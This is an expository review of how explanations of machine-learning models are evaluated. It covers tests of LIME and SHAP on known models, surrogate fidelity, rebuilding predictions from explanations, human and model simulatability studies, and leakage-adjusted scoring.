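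The ideal agent has to know how often each signal goes with each state, and researchers can only estimate this from data. Estimating it is harder when the signals are images or text. No two X-rays are identical, so an agent that treated each one as a separate signal would memorize every patient's diagnosis and score perfectly on that data. Guo and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that groups similar cases. It tries different numbers of groups and keeps the grouping with the highest payoff, provided that the payoff on new cases is at most 0.01 lower than on the cases it learned from.

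The benchmark then depends on how well the algorithm groups the cases. It is also no longer a guaranteed upper limit on people's performance, because they may notice details that the grouping removed. Guo and colleagues accept this and recommend showing participants the grouped version of each case, such as a composite of similar images. But doctors would not diagnose a patient from a composite image, and the participants in both re-analysed experiments read the full reviews.

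The estimate for the hotel reviews also looks high. If people's decisions were worth about 0.1 and this was a fifth of the theoretic value, the theoretic value was about 0.5. Half the reviews were fake, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and an ideal agent would have to identify nearly every fake from its text. Such accuracy is possible but well above the model's 87 per cent, and some of the difference may come from the grouping.

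People may also know things that are missing from the data, such as how a patient looks. Guo and colleagues suggest adding people's decisions to the model's features and checking whether the ideal agent's payoff rises. If it does, the higher payoff becomes the benchmark.

### Aims that are hard to express as one decision

Some reasons for wanting an explanation don't involve a decision with a known right answer. Buchholz's account allows for these, since his list of goals includes trust and grounds for contesting a decision. The mathematical version is narrower, though it can represent a refused applicant deciding whether to appeal, with the chance of success as the uncertain state. If the refusal was correct and the applicant wouldn't have appealed anyway, the explanation changes no action, so its value is zero. Many people would say the applicant is still owed the reasons, and American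 lenders must give them whether or not they are useful.

The framework is hard to apply to science for a different reason. The researchers in Oh's diabetes example could not have listed the possible discoveries beforehand, let alone assigned a payoff to each. Guo and colleagues extend the framework beyond single cases. In their debugging example, the actions are all the corrected models a developer might produce, and the payoff is accuracy on new data. This works because a developer can say in advance what counts as success.

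Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need interpretability mainly when they can't state a problem completely. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or define fairness precisely enough to cover every form of discrimination. If people could write down everything they wanted, they could often test for it directly. Kim made the same point about fairness and trust in her lecture. A method that requires a complete utility function is therefore easiest to apply to problems where people have the least need for explanations.

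Researchers can partly avoid this by planting a fault themselves, as Guo and colleagues did when they trained a model on toxic comments. The researchers can then score every decision because they know the right answer, while the tool's users don't. But the score covers only the kinds of fault they thought to plant, and a tool that helps people find toxic training data may not help them find a fault that nobody anticipated.

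## Whether post-hoc explainers describe the model truly

The three views disagree about how much it matters if an explanation is wrong about the model. Rudin thinks such an explanation should not be used for high-stakes decisions. On the functional view, the error matters only if it leads people to make worse decisions, and the random heatmaps suggest that even meaningless shading can help people make better ones. But for someone who wants to understand the model, an inaccurate explanation can only create false confidence.

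Nobody can check whether an explanation of a black box is correct, because nobody knows how the black box reaches its predictions. The cleanest test is therefore to run the explainer on a model whose workings the researchers know. LIME and SHAP are model-agnostic, so they can treat a linear formula exactly as they would a neural network. The tests of this kind described here date from 2021 to 2023 and used the software of that time.

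### Tests on linear models

Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, tested LIME and SHAP on 20 datasets with a number to predict and 20 with a category to predict. For a linear regression, they took the true score of feature $j$ to be its coefficient times its value, $w_jx_j$. A logistic regression has the same structure if the output is expressed as log odds:

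$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=w_0+\sum_j w_jx_j$$

They also used naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class, so its log odds are also a sum of one term per feature. LIME and SHAP had to explain the log odds instead of the probability so that their scores could be compared with the true ones.

For each test case, Rahnama and colleagues ranked the features twice, by the size of their true scores and by the size of the tool's scores. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They expected an accurate tool to average above about 0.7, and never below 0.5.

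| Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 |

Both tools passed on linear regression, where neither averaged below 0.74 on any dataset. They failed on many of the classification datasets, and Rahnama and colleagues concluded that people cannot trust the tools in their current state for high-stakes classification.

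The contrast is puzzling, because the log odds of a logistic regression are also a linear formula. Categorical features may be part of the reason. On the six of the 20 classification datasets that have only numerical features, LIME averaged 0.84 and SHAP averaged 0.68 for logistic regression. On the other 14, which include categories such as occupation, both tools averaged 0.01.

Some of this failure may come from how the study defined the truth. SHAP measures a feature's contribution relative to the feature's average, as $w_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[x_j])$, while the study measured it relative to zero. The two definitions agree for numerical features, which Rahnama and colleagues rescaled to have an average of zero. But they coded categories as columns of ones and zeros, whose averages are above zero. Suppose a logistic regression gives a weight of 2 to having a guarantor, and 30 per cent of applicants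 have one. For an applicant without a guarantor, the study's true score is 2 × 0 = 0, while the correct SHAP value is 2 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.6. The test would count this as a disagreement although neither number is wrong, and the study doesn't describe a correction. This can't explain all of the failure, because SHAP scored only 0.22 on a spam dataset with 58 numerical features and no categories, where LIME scored 0.86.

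The study also ran a sufficiency test, which needs no known answers because it checks whether the top-ranked features alone preserve the prediction. On naive Bayes, a third tool, local permutation importance, scored best on this test, although on average it was the least accurate of the three.

Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Through the looking glass*, tested whether explainers pick out the most important features of 35 transparent models. The features LIME picked were usually correct, but it often missed many other important ones. For decision trees, Velmurugan and colleagues counted every feature on the path to a prediction as important. But some conditions on a path can be redundant, as Izza and colleagues showed, so a tool that sensibly left those out would have scored lower.

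### Tests on models with curves and interactions

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, adjusted for SHAP's baseline and included models with interactions. They generated 2,000 random formulas, of which a typical example is

$$F(x)=x_1+e^{x_4}+\log(x_1x_4)+\frac{x_4}{x_1}$$

They also trained GAMs and neural networks on real data, restricting each network to a sum of smaller networks, each of which takes only some of the features as input. The contribution of each term is then known exactly.

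If a term uses two features, the true explanation has one number for the pair, but LIME and SHAP give a number for each feature. Carmichael and Scheirer's algorithm groups terms that share features and compares the true and explained totals for each group. For the hypothetical model that adds €100 to a flat's price only if the flat has both a lift and a balcony, the algorithm would accept €50 for each feature, but also €90 for one and €10 for the other. If every feature interacts with every other, there is only one group and the test checks only the grand total. An earlier version of the work, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021), included a separate score to flag such uninformative matches.

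They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 if the tool's scores are in the same proportions as the true ones, 1 if the two sets are unrelated, and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
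| FICO credit | GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO credit | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

SHAP was almost perfect on the tabular data, while LIME's scores for the FICO GAM were almost unrelated to the true ones. But SHAP's values for a group of features that interact only with each other always add up to the group's contribution minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer added the average back before comparing. An exact calculation of SHAP would therefore get a perfect score on every model in the study. SHAP's errors must come from approximations in the calculation, and the test provides little evidence about whether its way of dividing up an interaction helps anyone understand the model.

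LIME was at a disadvantage for a different reason. It estimates the model's slope near a case, and Carmichael and Scheirer multiplied this slope by the feature's value to get a contribution. Suppose a GAM contains the curve $x^2$ and a case has $x = 3$. The true contribution is 9. The curve's slope at that point is 6, so even a perfect local explanation would give a contribution of 6 × 3 = 18. LIME would score lower even though its slope correctly describes how the prediction responds to small changes in $x$.

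A user who interprets LIME's scores as contributions would still be misled, sometimes about something important. The Boston data include a feature based on the proportion of Black residents in each town. LIME recovered only the feature's average contribution to the neural network's predictions and missed how that contribution varied between towns, while SHAP tracked the variation closely. Someone who used LIME to audit the network for racial bias could have missed most of this pattern.

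On the random formulas, every explainer became less accurate as the formulas gained more features, more interactions and more features in each interaction. SHAP explained 91 per cent of the formulas and LIME 39 per cent. Failures often occurred because the tool tried input values for which the formula had no valid answer. Among the formulas with many features, LIME explained the simpler ones, which inflates its average.

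### Whether success on simple models carries over

Whether a tool that fails on simple models will also fail on complex ones depends on why it failed. Rahnama and colleagues argue that such a tool is very unlikely to succeed on complex models. But if LIME scores poorly because it reports slopes and is graded against contributions, the score doesn't show how well it estimates slopes in a neural network.

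An explainer's success on interpretable models carries over to black boxes even less reliably than its failure. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that their test can identify poor explainers but can't prove that one is faithful for all models, and Velmurugan and colleagues give a similar warning. In a linear regression, each feature makes a separate contribution that a single number can describe. People mostly use black boxes because they can also represent interactions, and for an interaction there may be no true number for each feature. The pricing model, for example, doesn't determine how much of the €100 belongs to the lift. SHAP splits it equally because of rules that Lundberg and Lee chose as reasonable, and no test could show that this split is the correct one. Researchers therefore need tests they can run directly on black boxes, and they usually compare outputs.

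### Surrogates and models trained directly

A global surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate a black box across all cases. Researchers usually measure its fidelity by how often the two give the same answer. In *An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations*, Mahya and Fürnkranz (2023) asked whether a surrogate matches a black box any better than a simple model trained on the same data without using the black box.

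The black boxes were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The surrogate method, GLocalX, explains the forest's individual predictions with rules, then merges the rules into one short set. The comparison method, JRip, is a 1990s algorithm that learns rules from the data.

| Dataset | GLocalX accuracy | GLocalX fidelity | JRip accuracy | JRip fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
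| Adult income | 0.762 | 0.942 | 0.839 | 0.957 |
| German credit | 0.700 | 0.764 | 0.712 | 0.809 |
| NHANES health survey | 0.788 | 0.819 | 0.823 | 0.838 |
| COMPAS | 0.756 | 0.804 | 0.782 | 0.836 |

On all four datasets, JRip's predictions matched the forest's more often than those of the forest's own surrogate did. Mahya and Fürnkranz's explanation is that well-trained models of the same data tend to agree because they all approximate the same outcomes.

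If the income figures all come from the same test cases, they support a stronger conclusion, that JRip was more accurate than the black-box forest and there was no reason to use the forest or explain it. When two models each answer yes or no, their accuracies can't differ by more than the share of cases on which they disagree. JRip disagreed with the forest on 4.3 per cent of cases, so the forest's accuracy was at least 0.796. GLocalX disagreed with it on 5.8 per cent, so the forest's accuracy was at most 0.820, below JRip's 0.839.

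The comparison slightly favours JRip, which learned from 80 per cent of the data. The forest trained on 60 per cent, and GLocalX built its rules from another 20 per cent. JRip also used 28 rules on the income data, compared with GLocalX's 10, though a version of GLocalX with 26 rules had an even lower fidelity of 0.929.

Mahya and Fürnkranz also compared a GAM that includes pairs of features with MAPLE, an explainer that fits local linear models. They report that the GAM outperformed MAPLE on every dataset, but in their figures MAPLE had higher fidelity on bank marketing data and higher accuracy on credit card fraud data. The comparison is less informative because they reduced both methods to a single weight per feature, which discarded the GAM's curves.

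The income data also show that two sets of rules can have high fidelity to a model but give different reasons for its predictions. The rules that Mahya and Fürnkranz print from JRip predict a high income mainly for married people with certain jobs, qualifications or capital gains, while those from GLocalX use age, working hours and capital gains. Both sets agree with the forest more than 94 per cent of the time, but Mahya and Fürnkranz did not check which features the forest relied on. JRip's rules are therefore a good replacement for the forest, but it is unclear whether they explain it well.

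### Turning an explanation into a predictor

Jacob Selbæk and Hugo Hammer devised a similar test for SHAP and LIME in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, published in September 2026. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, they reason, someone should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For SHAP, the procedure is:

1. Calculate SHAP values for a sample of the training cases.
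2. For each feature, sort these cases by the feature's value and divide them into 20 groups of about equal size. Average the feature's SHAP values in each group and join the averages with straight lines to form a curve.
3. For a new case, read the height of each curve at the case's value, then add up the heights and the model's average prediction.

In symbols, the rebuilt predictor is

$$g(x)=\bar f+\sum_j c_j(x_j)$$

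where $\bar f$ is the average prediction and $c_j$ is the curve for feature $j$. LIME's coefficients go through the same steps after being multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. Partial dependence plots are already curves, so they only need adding up.

Selbæk and Hammer kept the last step crude because a flexible algorithm could learn to make up for poor explanations, so its score would partly reflect its own ability. They also warn against predicting a new case from the total SHAP values of similar cases. These totals always equal the prediction minus the average prediction, so invented SHAP values with the right totals would score just as well.

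They tested the explainers on 13 real datasets and four types of black box. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the black box's predictions that the rebuilt predictor reproduces on new cases. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Source of the curves | As built | Curves shuffled | Curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
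| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |
| No explainer | – | – | 0.781 |

Shuffling assigns the heights of each curve to the wrong feature values. When Selbæk and Hammer did this, the scores collapsed, which shows that the measure depends on how each feature is explained. For the last column, they multiplied each curve by the constant that gave the best fit on the training data. LIME gained the most because its curves had roughly useful shapes but were too flat, a result of its software shrinking coefficients towards zero.

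The bottom row shows the results of averaging the black box's predictions in each group, without an explainer. This control was meant to check whether SHAP's lead came from the averaging step, and it didn't. The row is also the closest the study comes to measuring marginal gain, and read that way, it suggests the tools added little. SHAP improved on the averages by only 0.042, and LIME did worse than them, although the paper states that this control lost to every explanation method.

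### Why additive explanations have a ceiling

Because the rebuilt predictor adds up one curve per feature, it can't reproduce an interaction. Suppose half of all flats have a lift and half have a balcony, independently of each other, and the model adds €100 only for flats with both. The average addition is €25 across all flats, €50 among those with a lift and zero among those without. The lift's curve is therefore +€25 for flats with a lift and −€25 for flats without one. The balcony's curve has the same values.

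| Flat | Model | Average plus both curves | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift and balcony | 100 | 25 + 25 + 25 = 75 | 25 |
| Lift only | 0 | 25 + 25 − 25 = 25 | −25 |
| Balcony only | 0 | 25 − 25 + 25 = 25 | −25 |
| Neither | 0 | 25 − 25 − 25 = −25 | 25 |

The squared error is 625 for every flat and the variance of the model's output is 1,875, so $R^2$ is 1 − 625/1,875, or two-thirds. No other pair of curves could do better. Among flats with a lift, the errors of 25 and −25 average to zero, and the same is true of flats without a lift, with a balcony or without one. Changing the height of a curve at any point would therefore increase the total squared error. Selbæk and Hammer prove more generally that if the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive approximation of any model, and whatever it misses is due to interactions.

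This ceiling applies to the curves, not to SHAP's explanation of a single flat. For a flat with both features, SHAP assigns €37.50 to each, which together with the average of €25 gives exactly €100. For a flat with only a lift, it assigns €12.50 to the lift and −€37.50 to the missing balcony, which with the same average gives zero. The curve for the lift keeps only the average of €37.50 and €12.50. A person who read both explanations might notice that a lift is worth more in a flat with a balcony, but the rebuilt predictor cannot use this.

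When features are correlated, partial dependence is no longer guaranteed to give the best curves. SHAP scored 0.005 lower than partial dependence on synthetic data with independent features, but 0.096 higher on the real datasets. The partial dependence score is therefore not a reliable measure of how much an additive explanation could have conveyed when features are correlated.

### What the gaps in accuracy mean

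Selbæk and Hammer also used AUC to test how well the rebuilt predictors ranked cases by their actual outcomes. Only eight of their real datasets have yes-or-no outcomes.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| GAM trained on the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

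The gap of 0.017 between the black box and the GAM is the performance lost by choosing a readable model. In 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black box would rank about 83 pairs in the wrong order and the GAM about 100. The black-box figure is an average over four types, and a buyer would choose the best, so the real loss could be larger. But this GAM had no terms for pairs of features, and adding some might have reduced the gap.

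The gap of 0.022 between the black box and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP measures how much of the black box's ability to rank patients is missing from the curves. The gap doesn't make any patient's prediction worse, because a hospital that keeps the black box also keeps its accuracy of 0.917. Selbæk and Hammer attribute what is missing to interactions. If they are right, the black box's advantage over the GAM, which also lacks interactions, has the same source. The hospital would then be accepting an opaque model to correctly rank about 17 more pairs of patients in every 1,000, and the curves are least able to explain those pairs.

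The score of 0.895 measures agreement with the outcomes rather than with the model, so it also can't show that SHAP is faithful. The GAM was fitted without the black box and scored 0.900, so by this standard it would explain the black box better than SHAP does. The $R^2$ of 0.798 is more relevant, and it means that the curves failed to reproduce about a fifth of the variation in the black boxes' predictions.

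Rudin points out that an explanation can reach a model's predictions from different features, and even an $R^2$ of 1 would not rule this out. If income and education rise together in a lender's records, an explanation could credit the wrong one, and the mistake would show only when someone with, for example, a doctorate and a low income applied. Carmichael and Scheirer found that the rank correlation between explainers' predictive accuracy and their faithfulness varied widely between models. It was 1.0 for the COMPAS neural network but only 0.2 for the FICO GAM, though these figures are rough because so few explainers were ranked.

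Several other measures of explanation quality are less reliable than this one. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, by adding noise or shuffling the curves, and checked how often each measure scored the original higher. Their own measure did so 97 per cent of the time and an older one, faithfulness correlation, 98 per cent, a difference too small to show which is better. Another measure, infidelity, scored the original above the shuffled version only 35 per cent of the time. Measures that favour explanations concentrated on a few features also usually gave the damaged version the higher score. These measures were never meant to test faithfulness, but a reader who sees them in a benchmark alongside measures that were could easily assume that a higher score means a truer explanation.

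Averages can also hide the worst failures. Selbæk and Hammer left out one dataset because partial dependence misdescribed one of its models so badly that the result dominated every average. They admit that leaving it out removed their clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. For high-stakes uses, Carmichael and Scheirer would judge an explainer by its worst explanation.

### Holding readable models to the same standard

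Jacovi and Goldberg insist that readable models be tested, and they cite attention weights as an example. Researchers presented these weights as a built-in explanation until others produced evidence that the weights could be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject asking people to judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model.

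They found that existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they describe without endorsing:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.

The lift and the balcony violate the third assumption. The first assumption gives strange results for readable models. Two decision trees can make identical decisions even if one splits on income first and the other on debt. Someone who reads the trees will describe them differently, and both descriptions will be exact, but reading them would count as an unfaithful method under a test based on the first assumption.

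Some readable models need testing more than others. A list of three rules is itself the computation, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong. The conclusions people draw from a readable model may still need testing. For example, people may assume that the feature with the largest coefficient matters most, which was false in Rousseeuw's formula for horsepower. Models that are only partly readable, such as networks with attention, need testing most because their designers claim that one visible component explains the whole model.

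Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explainer to be unfaithful somewhere, because an explanation leaves things out. They think finding more counterexamples is unproductive and would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a region of the inputs. The tests on known models support this approach, since LIME did well on linear regressions and badly on GAMs.

A measure for individual cases would also partly answer Rudin's objection that users can't tell which explanations are wrong. In a basic version using Selbæk and Hammer's method, a program could compare the rebuilt prediction with the black box's prediction for each applicant or patient, and warn the user when the two are far apart. This would catch cases where an interaction matters a great deal, but it would miss explanations that give the right prediction and attribute it to the wrong feature.

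## Scoring how much an explanation helps someone predict the model

A program can rebuild most of a black box's predictions from SHAP values that would mean little to a loan officer. To find out whether people learn anything from an explanation, researchers ask them to predict the model's outputs with and without it, and subtract:

$$\text{Sim}=\text{accuracy with explanations}-\text{accuracy without explanations}$$

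Accuracy here means agreement with the model, even when the model is wrong.

### Testing the same people twice

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics on two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The main test had four stages:

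1. Participants studied 16 cases with the true answers and the network's predictions.
2. They predicted the network's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They studied the first 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the network's output for the same new cases as in stage 2, again without explanations of those cases.

Hase and Bansal kept explanations out of the prediction stages because many explanations reveal the model's output. LIME, for example, includes a predicted probability, so anyone who saw it could read off the likely answer.

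In a second test, which Hase and Bansal call counterfactual simulation, participants saw a case and the network's prediction for it, then predicted the network's output for an altered version. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original prediction.

Someone who understands film reviews but knows nothing about the network could try to predict its output by giving the correct answer for every review. The network was right about 81 per cent of the time, so this person would score about 81 per cent without understanding the network. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of the network's correct and incorrect predictions, which lowers the expected score for this strategy to 50 per cent.

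Before seeing explanations, participants averaged 63 per cent accuracy on the reviews and 71 per cent on the income data. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed afterwards, combining both tests, with 95 per cent intervals. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the prediction. The prototype method shows a similar stored case, the decision boundary method shows a series of edits that would reverse the prediction, and the composite combines all four methods.

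| Explanation | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on the income data produced a clear gain. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same responses by type of test instead, the only clear gain was 9.5 points for prototypes in the counterfactual test. These two gains are weak evidence, because the two groupings make 20 comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if no explanation worked.

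An explanation of one prediction may reveal little about how the model will treat a changed input. In one case, the network rated the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Its prediction became negative when "teary" replaced "bittersweet", "vibrant" replaced "rich" and "devoid" replaced "human". LIME's explanation of the original prediction gave five words weights below 0.04 and had a constant of 0.91, so it did not suggest that these changes would matter. Participants who saw explanations of various kinds predicted the new output correctly only 7 times out of 13.

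Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed the reasons for the prediction. LIME and the composite got the highest ratings, but the composite did not clearly improve accuracy on either dataset. On the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so a researcher could not have used the ratings to tell which explanations worked.

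Participants always saw the explanations in the second round, after more practice, so practice could account for some of any improvement that Hase and Bansal attribute to the explanations. A group that studied the 16 cases twice without explanations would have measured the practice effect. The effect was probably small, because the composite group went through the same repetition and gained only 0.3 points on the income data.

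### Separate groups and a meaningless map

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) avoided the practice effect in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* by putting each of 1,150 online participants in a single condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with a classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. One group saw no explanations. Six groups saw saliency maps, each from a different method, while studying but not during the tests. A control group saw maps from a program that marked whatever stood out visually in each image, without using the classifier.

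The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds, in per cent, for each of the three tasks.

| Task | No explanation | Control map | Best saliency method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6 | 58.6 | 82.5 |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2 | 76.7 | 85.0 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9 | 56.1 | 60.0 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. It got half the images wrong, so people who merely recognised huskies were bad at predicting its output. Maps that highlighted the background raised people's prediction accuracy by up to 21 points.

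The control maps gave no such benefit, so the gains on huskies and leaves did not come from looking at the images more carefully. In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, by contrast, even random heatmaps raised accuracy, probably by making people follow the model's label more often. Colin and colleagues showed their test images without the model's label, so greater trust in the classifier could not raise the score. They conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but on the leaves the control group did slightly better than the group without explanations.

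None of the six methods clearly helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps show which parts of an image a classifier uses, but not which features of those parts. For example, a map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether the classifier responds to their shape or their width. Across the three tasks, the maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. A standard faithfulness test, which removes the highlighted pixels and measures the drop in the classifier's score, did not predict which maps would help people.

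Colin and colleagues report a ratio instead of a difference. After $K$ study images, the score is

$$\text{Utility}_K=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanations}}{\text{accuracy without explanations}}$$

and they combine the results for 5, 10 and 15 images into one number. The best method scored 1.34 on huskies, 1.13 on leaves and 1.00 on foxes. A ratio favours tools that start from a low baseline. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent scores 1.20 and a rise from 80 to 90 per cent scores only 1.125, although the second tool has halved people's errors and the first has removed a fifth of them.

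### A trained model in place of the person

Participants in these experiments studied about 16 cases each, which may be too few to learn how a complex model behaves. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, replaced the person with a second model, the student, which can train on thousands of predictions by the first model, the teacher. They compare the student to someone who wants to get into graduate school and studies past applications and decisions. If the admissions committee also published its reasons, useful ones would help the applicant predict later decisions, while a remark that there had been too many applications would not. The score is

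$$\text{Sim}=A(f_{S,\hat E},\,f_T)-A(f_{S,\hat D},\,f_T)$$

where $f_T$ is the teacher, $f_{S,\hat E}$ is a student that trained on the teacher's predictions with explanations, and $f_{S,\hat D}$ is a student that trained on the same predictions without them. $A$ is the share of new cases on which student and teacher agree. The student never sees an explanation of a new case.

In the main experiment, the teacher classified film reviews, and each explanation marked 10 per cent of the words as important. Pruthi and colleagues trained the student either to direct its attention weights to the marked words or to predict both the teacher's answer and which words were marked.

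They also tested two kinds of worthless explanation. One marked random words. The other, which they call trivial, marked the first tenth of the review if the teacher's answer was positive and the second tenth if it was negative. Anyone who saw a trivial explanation during the test could work out the teacher's answer from it, but would learn nothing about how the teacher reached that answer.

The table gives percentage agreement with the teacher for two students. The first is a BERT language model that used 2,000 reviews and the attention method. The second is a smaller network, an LSTM, that used 4,000 reviews and the prediction method.

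| Source of the marks | BERT student | LSTM student |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| Random | 92.4 | 75.8 |
| Trivial | 88.3 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 77.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6 | 78.8 |
| Teacher's attention | 95.2 | 78.1 |

The teacher's own attention weights helped the BERT student more than any other explanation did, and they added between 1.4 and 2.6 points across all the BERT students. For the LSTM student they added 7 points, but random marks added 4.7 and trivial marks 6.3. Pruthi and colleagues do not mark the gains from random and trivial marks as statistically significant, and they conclude that trivial explanations do not score well on their test. That is true of the BERT student in the table, but the LSTM student may have benefited from the extra exercise of predicting marks, whatever the marks were. A comparison with random marks is therefore more informative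 than a comparison with no marks.

LIME's explanations did not help this BERT student predict the model, but LIME scored highest on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two tests that delete words from the input. Pruthi and colleagues point out that LIME also learns from texts with missing words, which may explain its high scores on those tests.

A student could imitate the teacher perfectly if the explanation were a complete list of the teacher's weights. Pruthi and colleagues avoid this by allowing only formats that people can read, such as marked words. But the student learns from marked words by adjusting millions of weights, which people don't do, so the explanations that help it most may not be the best ones for people.

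### When the explanation gives away the answer

Hiding explanations during the test is not always realistic, because a doctor or loan officer normally reads an explanation of the case at hand. But participants who can see the explanation may simply read the model's output from it, which researchers call label leakage.

Explanations in ordinary language are especially prone to leakage. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what might happen to marathon runners who push too hard. The options are passing out, death and exhaustion, and a model's explanation is that someone who runs too hard is "likely to be exhausted". A reader can pick out the model's answer from those words without learning how the model chose it.

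A single figure for the gain can hide this problem. In the following invented experiment, people predict a model's output in 1,000 trials.

| Type of trial | Trials | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation reveals the answer | 600 | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Explanation does not reveal it | 400 | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| All trials | 1,000 | 70% | 82% | 12 points |

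The overall gain of 12 points comes entirely from trials in which people could read the answer from the explanation. In the other 400 trials, the explanations did not help people predict the model.

Hase and colleagues separate the two groups with a further test. They show the explanation, without the input, to a simulator, which is the person or program that predicts the model's output. If the simulator still predicts the output correctly, the trial counts as leaking. They then calculate the gain within each group and average the two:

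$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1)$$

Here $\text{LAS}_0$ is the gain in the trials that don't leak and $\text{LAS}_1$ is the gain in those that do. In the example, the leakage-adjusted score is (0 + 20)/2, or 10.

The adjustment therefore lowers the score only from 12 to 10, even though the whole gain came from leaking trials. It can even raise the score. If only 400 trials had leaked, with a gain of 30 points, the overall gain would still be 12, but the adjusted score would be 15. Equal weighting prevents the larger group from dominating the result, but it doesn't remove the effect of leakage. To see whether explanations convey more than the answer, one has to look at $\text{LAS}_0$ separately.

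Hase and colleagues keep the leaking trials because they don't consider leakage a fault in itself. They estimate that explanations written by people leak about 85 per cent of the time on one dataset and 97 per cent on the other. But when nearly all explanations leak, half of the score depends on the few trials that don't. Pruthi and colleagues add that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks.

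The division into groups is also rough. With three possible answers, a simulator that learns nothing from an explanation still guesses correctly about a third of the time, and those trials count as leaking. The nonleaking group includes both uninformative explanations and ones that point to the wrong answer.

The adjusted score can still reveal problems that accuracy hides. One of Hase and colleagues' systems judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained its answers. With these explanations, the simulator predicted 93.7 per cent of the outputs, but the adjusted score was −15.8 because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the simulator. Explanations written by people scored 4.3 on the same task. When Hase and colleagues asked online workers to rate explanations, the ratings followed leakage more closely than they followed the adjusted score. People may therefore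 prefer explanations that restate the answer.

### Counting the questions a system can answer

A different approach avoids predictions altogether and scores the text that a system shows its users. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, start from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's view that explaining means answering questions with the intention of producing understanding. Their Degree of Explainability measures how fully a text answers basic questions such as why, how, what and when about each aspect of a subject. A program calculates it as follows:

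1. The researcher lists the aspects that need explaining, such as a patient's risk of heart disease and the factors that affect it.
2. The program combines each aspect with each type of question.
3. It splits the text into short statements, and a language model scores how relevant each statement is to each question. The program ignores scores below 0.15 and removes near-duplicates.
4. It adds up the scores for each question and averages the totals.

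In symbols,

$$\text{average DoX}=\frac{1}{|Q|\,|A|}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{a\in A}P(q,a)$$

where $Q$ is the set of question types, $A$ is the set of aspects, and $P(q,a)$ is the total relevance of the text's statements to question $q$ about aspect $a$. For a list of aspects to do with heart disease, a sentence that says angina happens when part of the heart lacks oxygen scores 0.29. A sentence about getting an article published scores zero.

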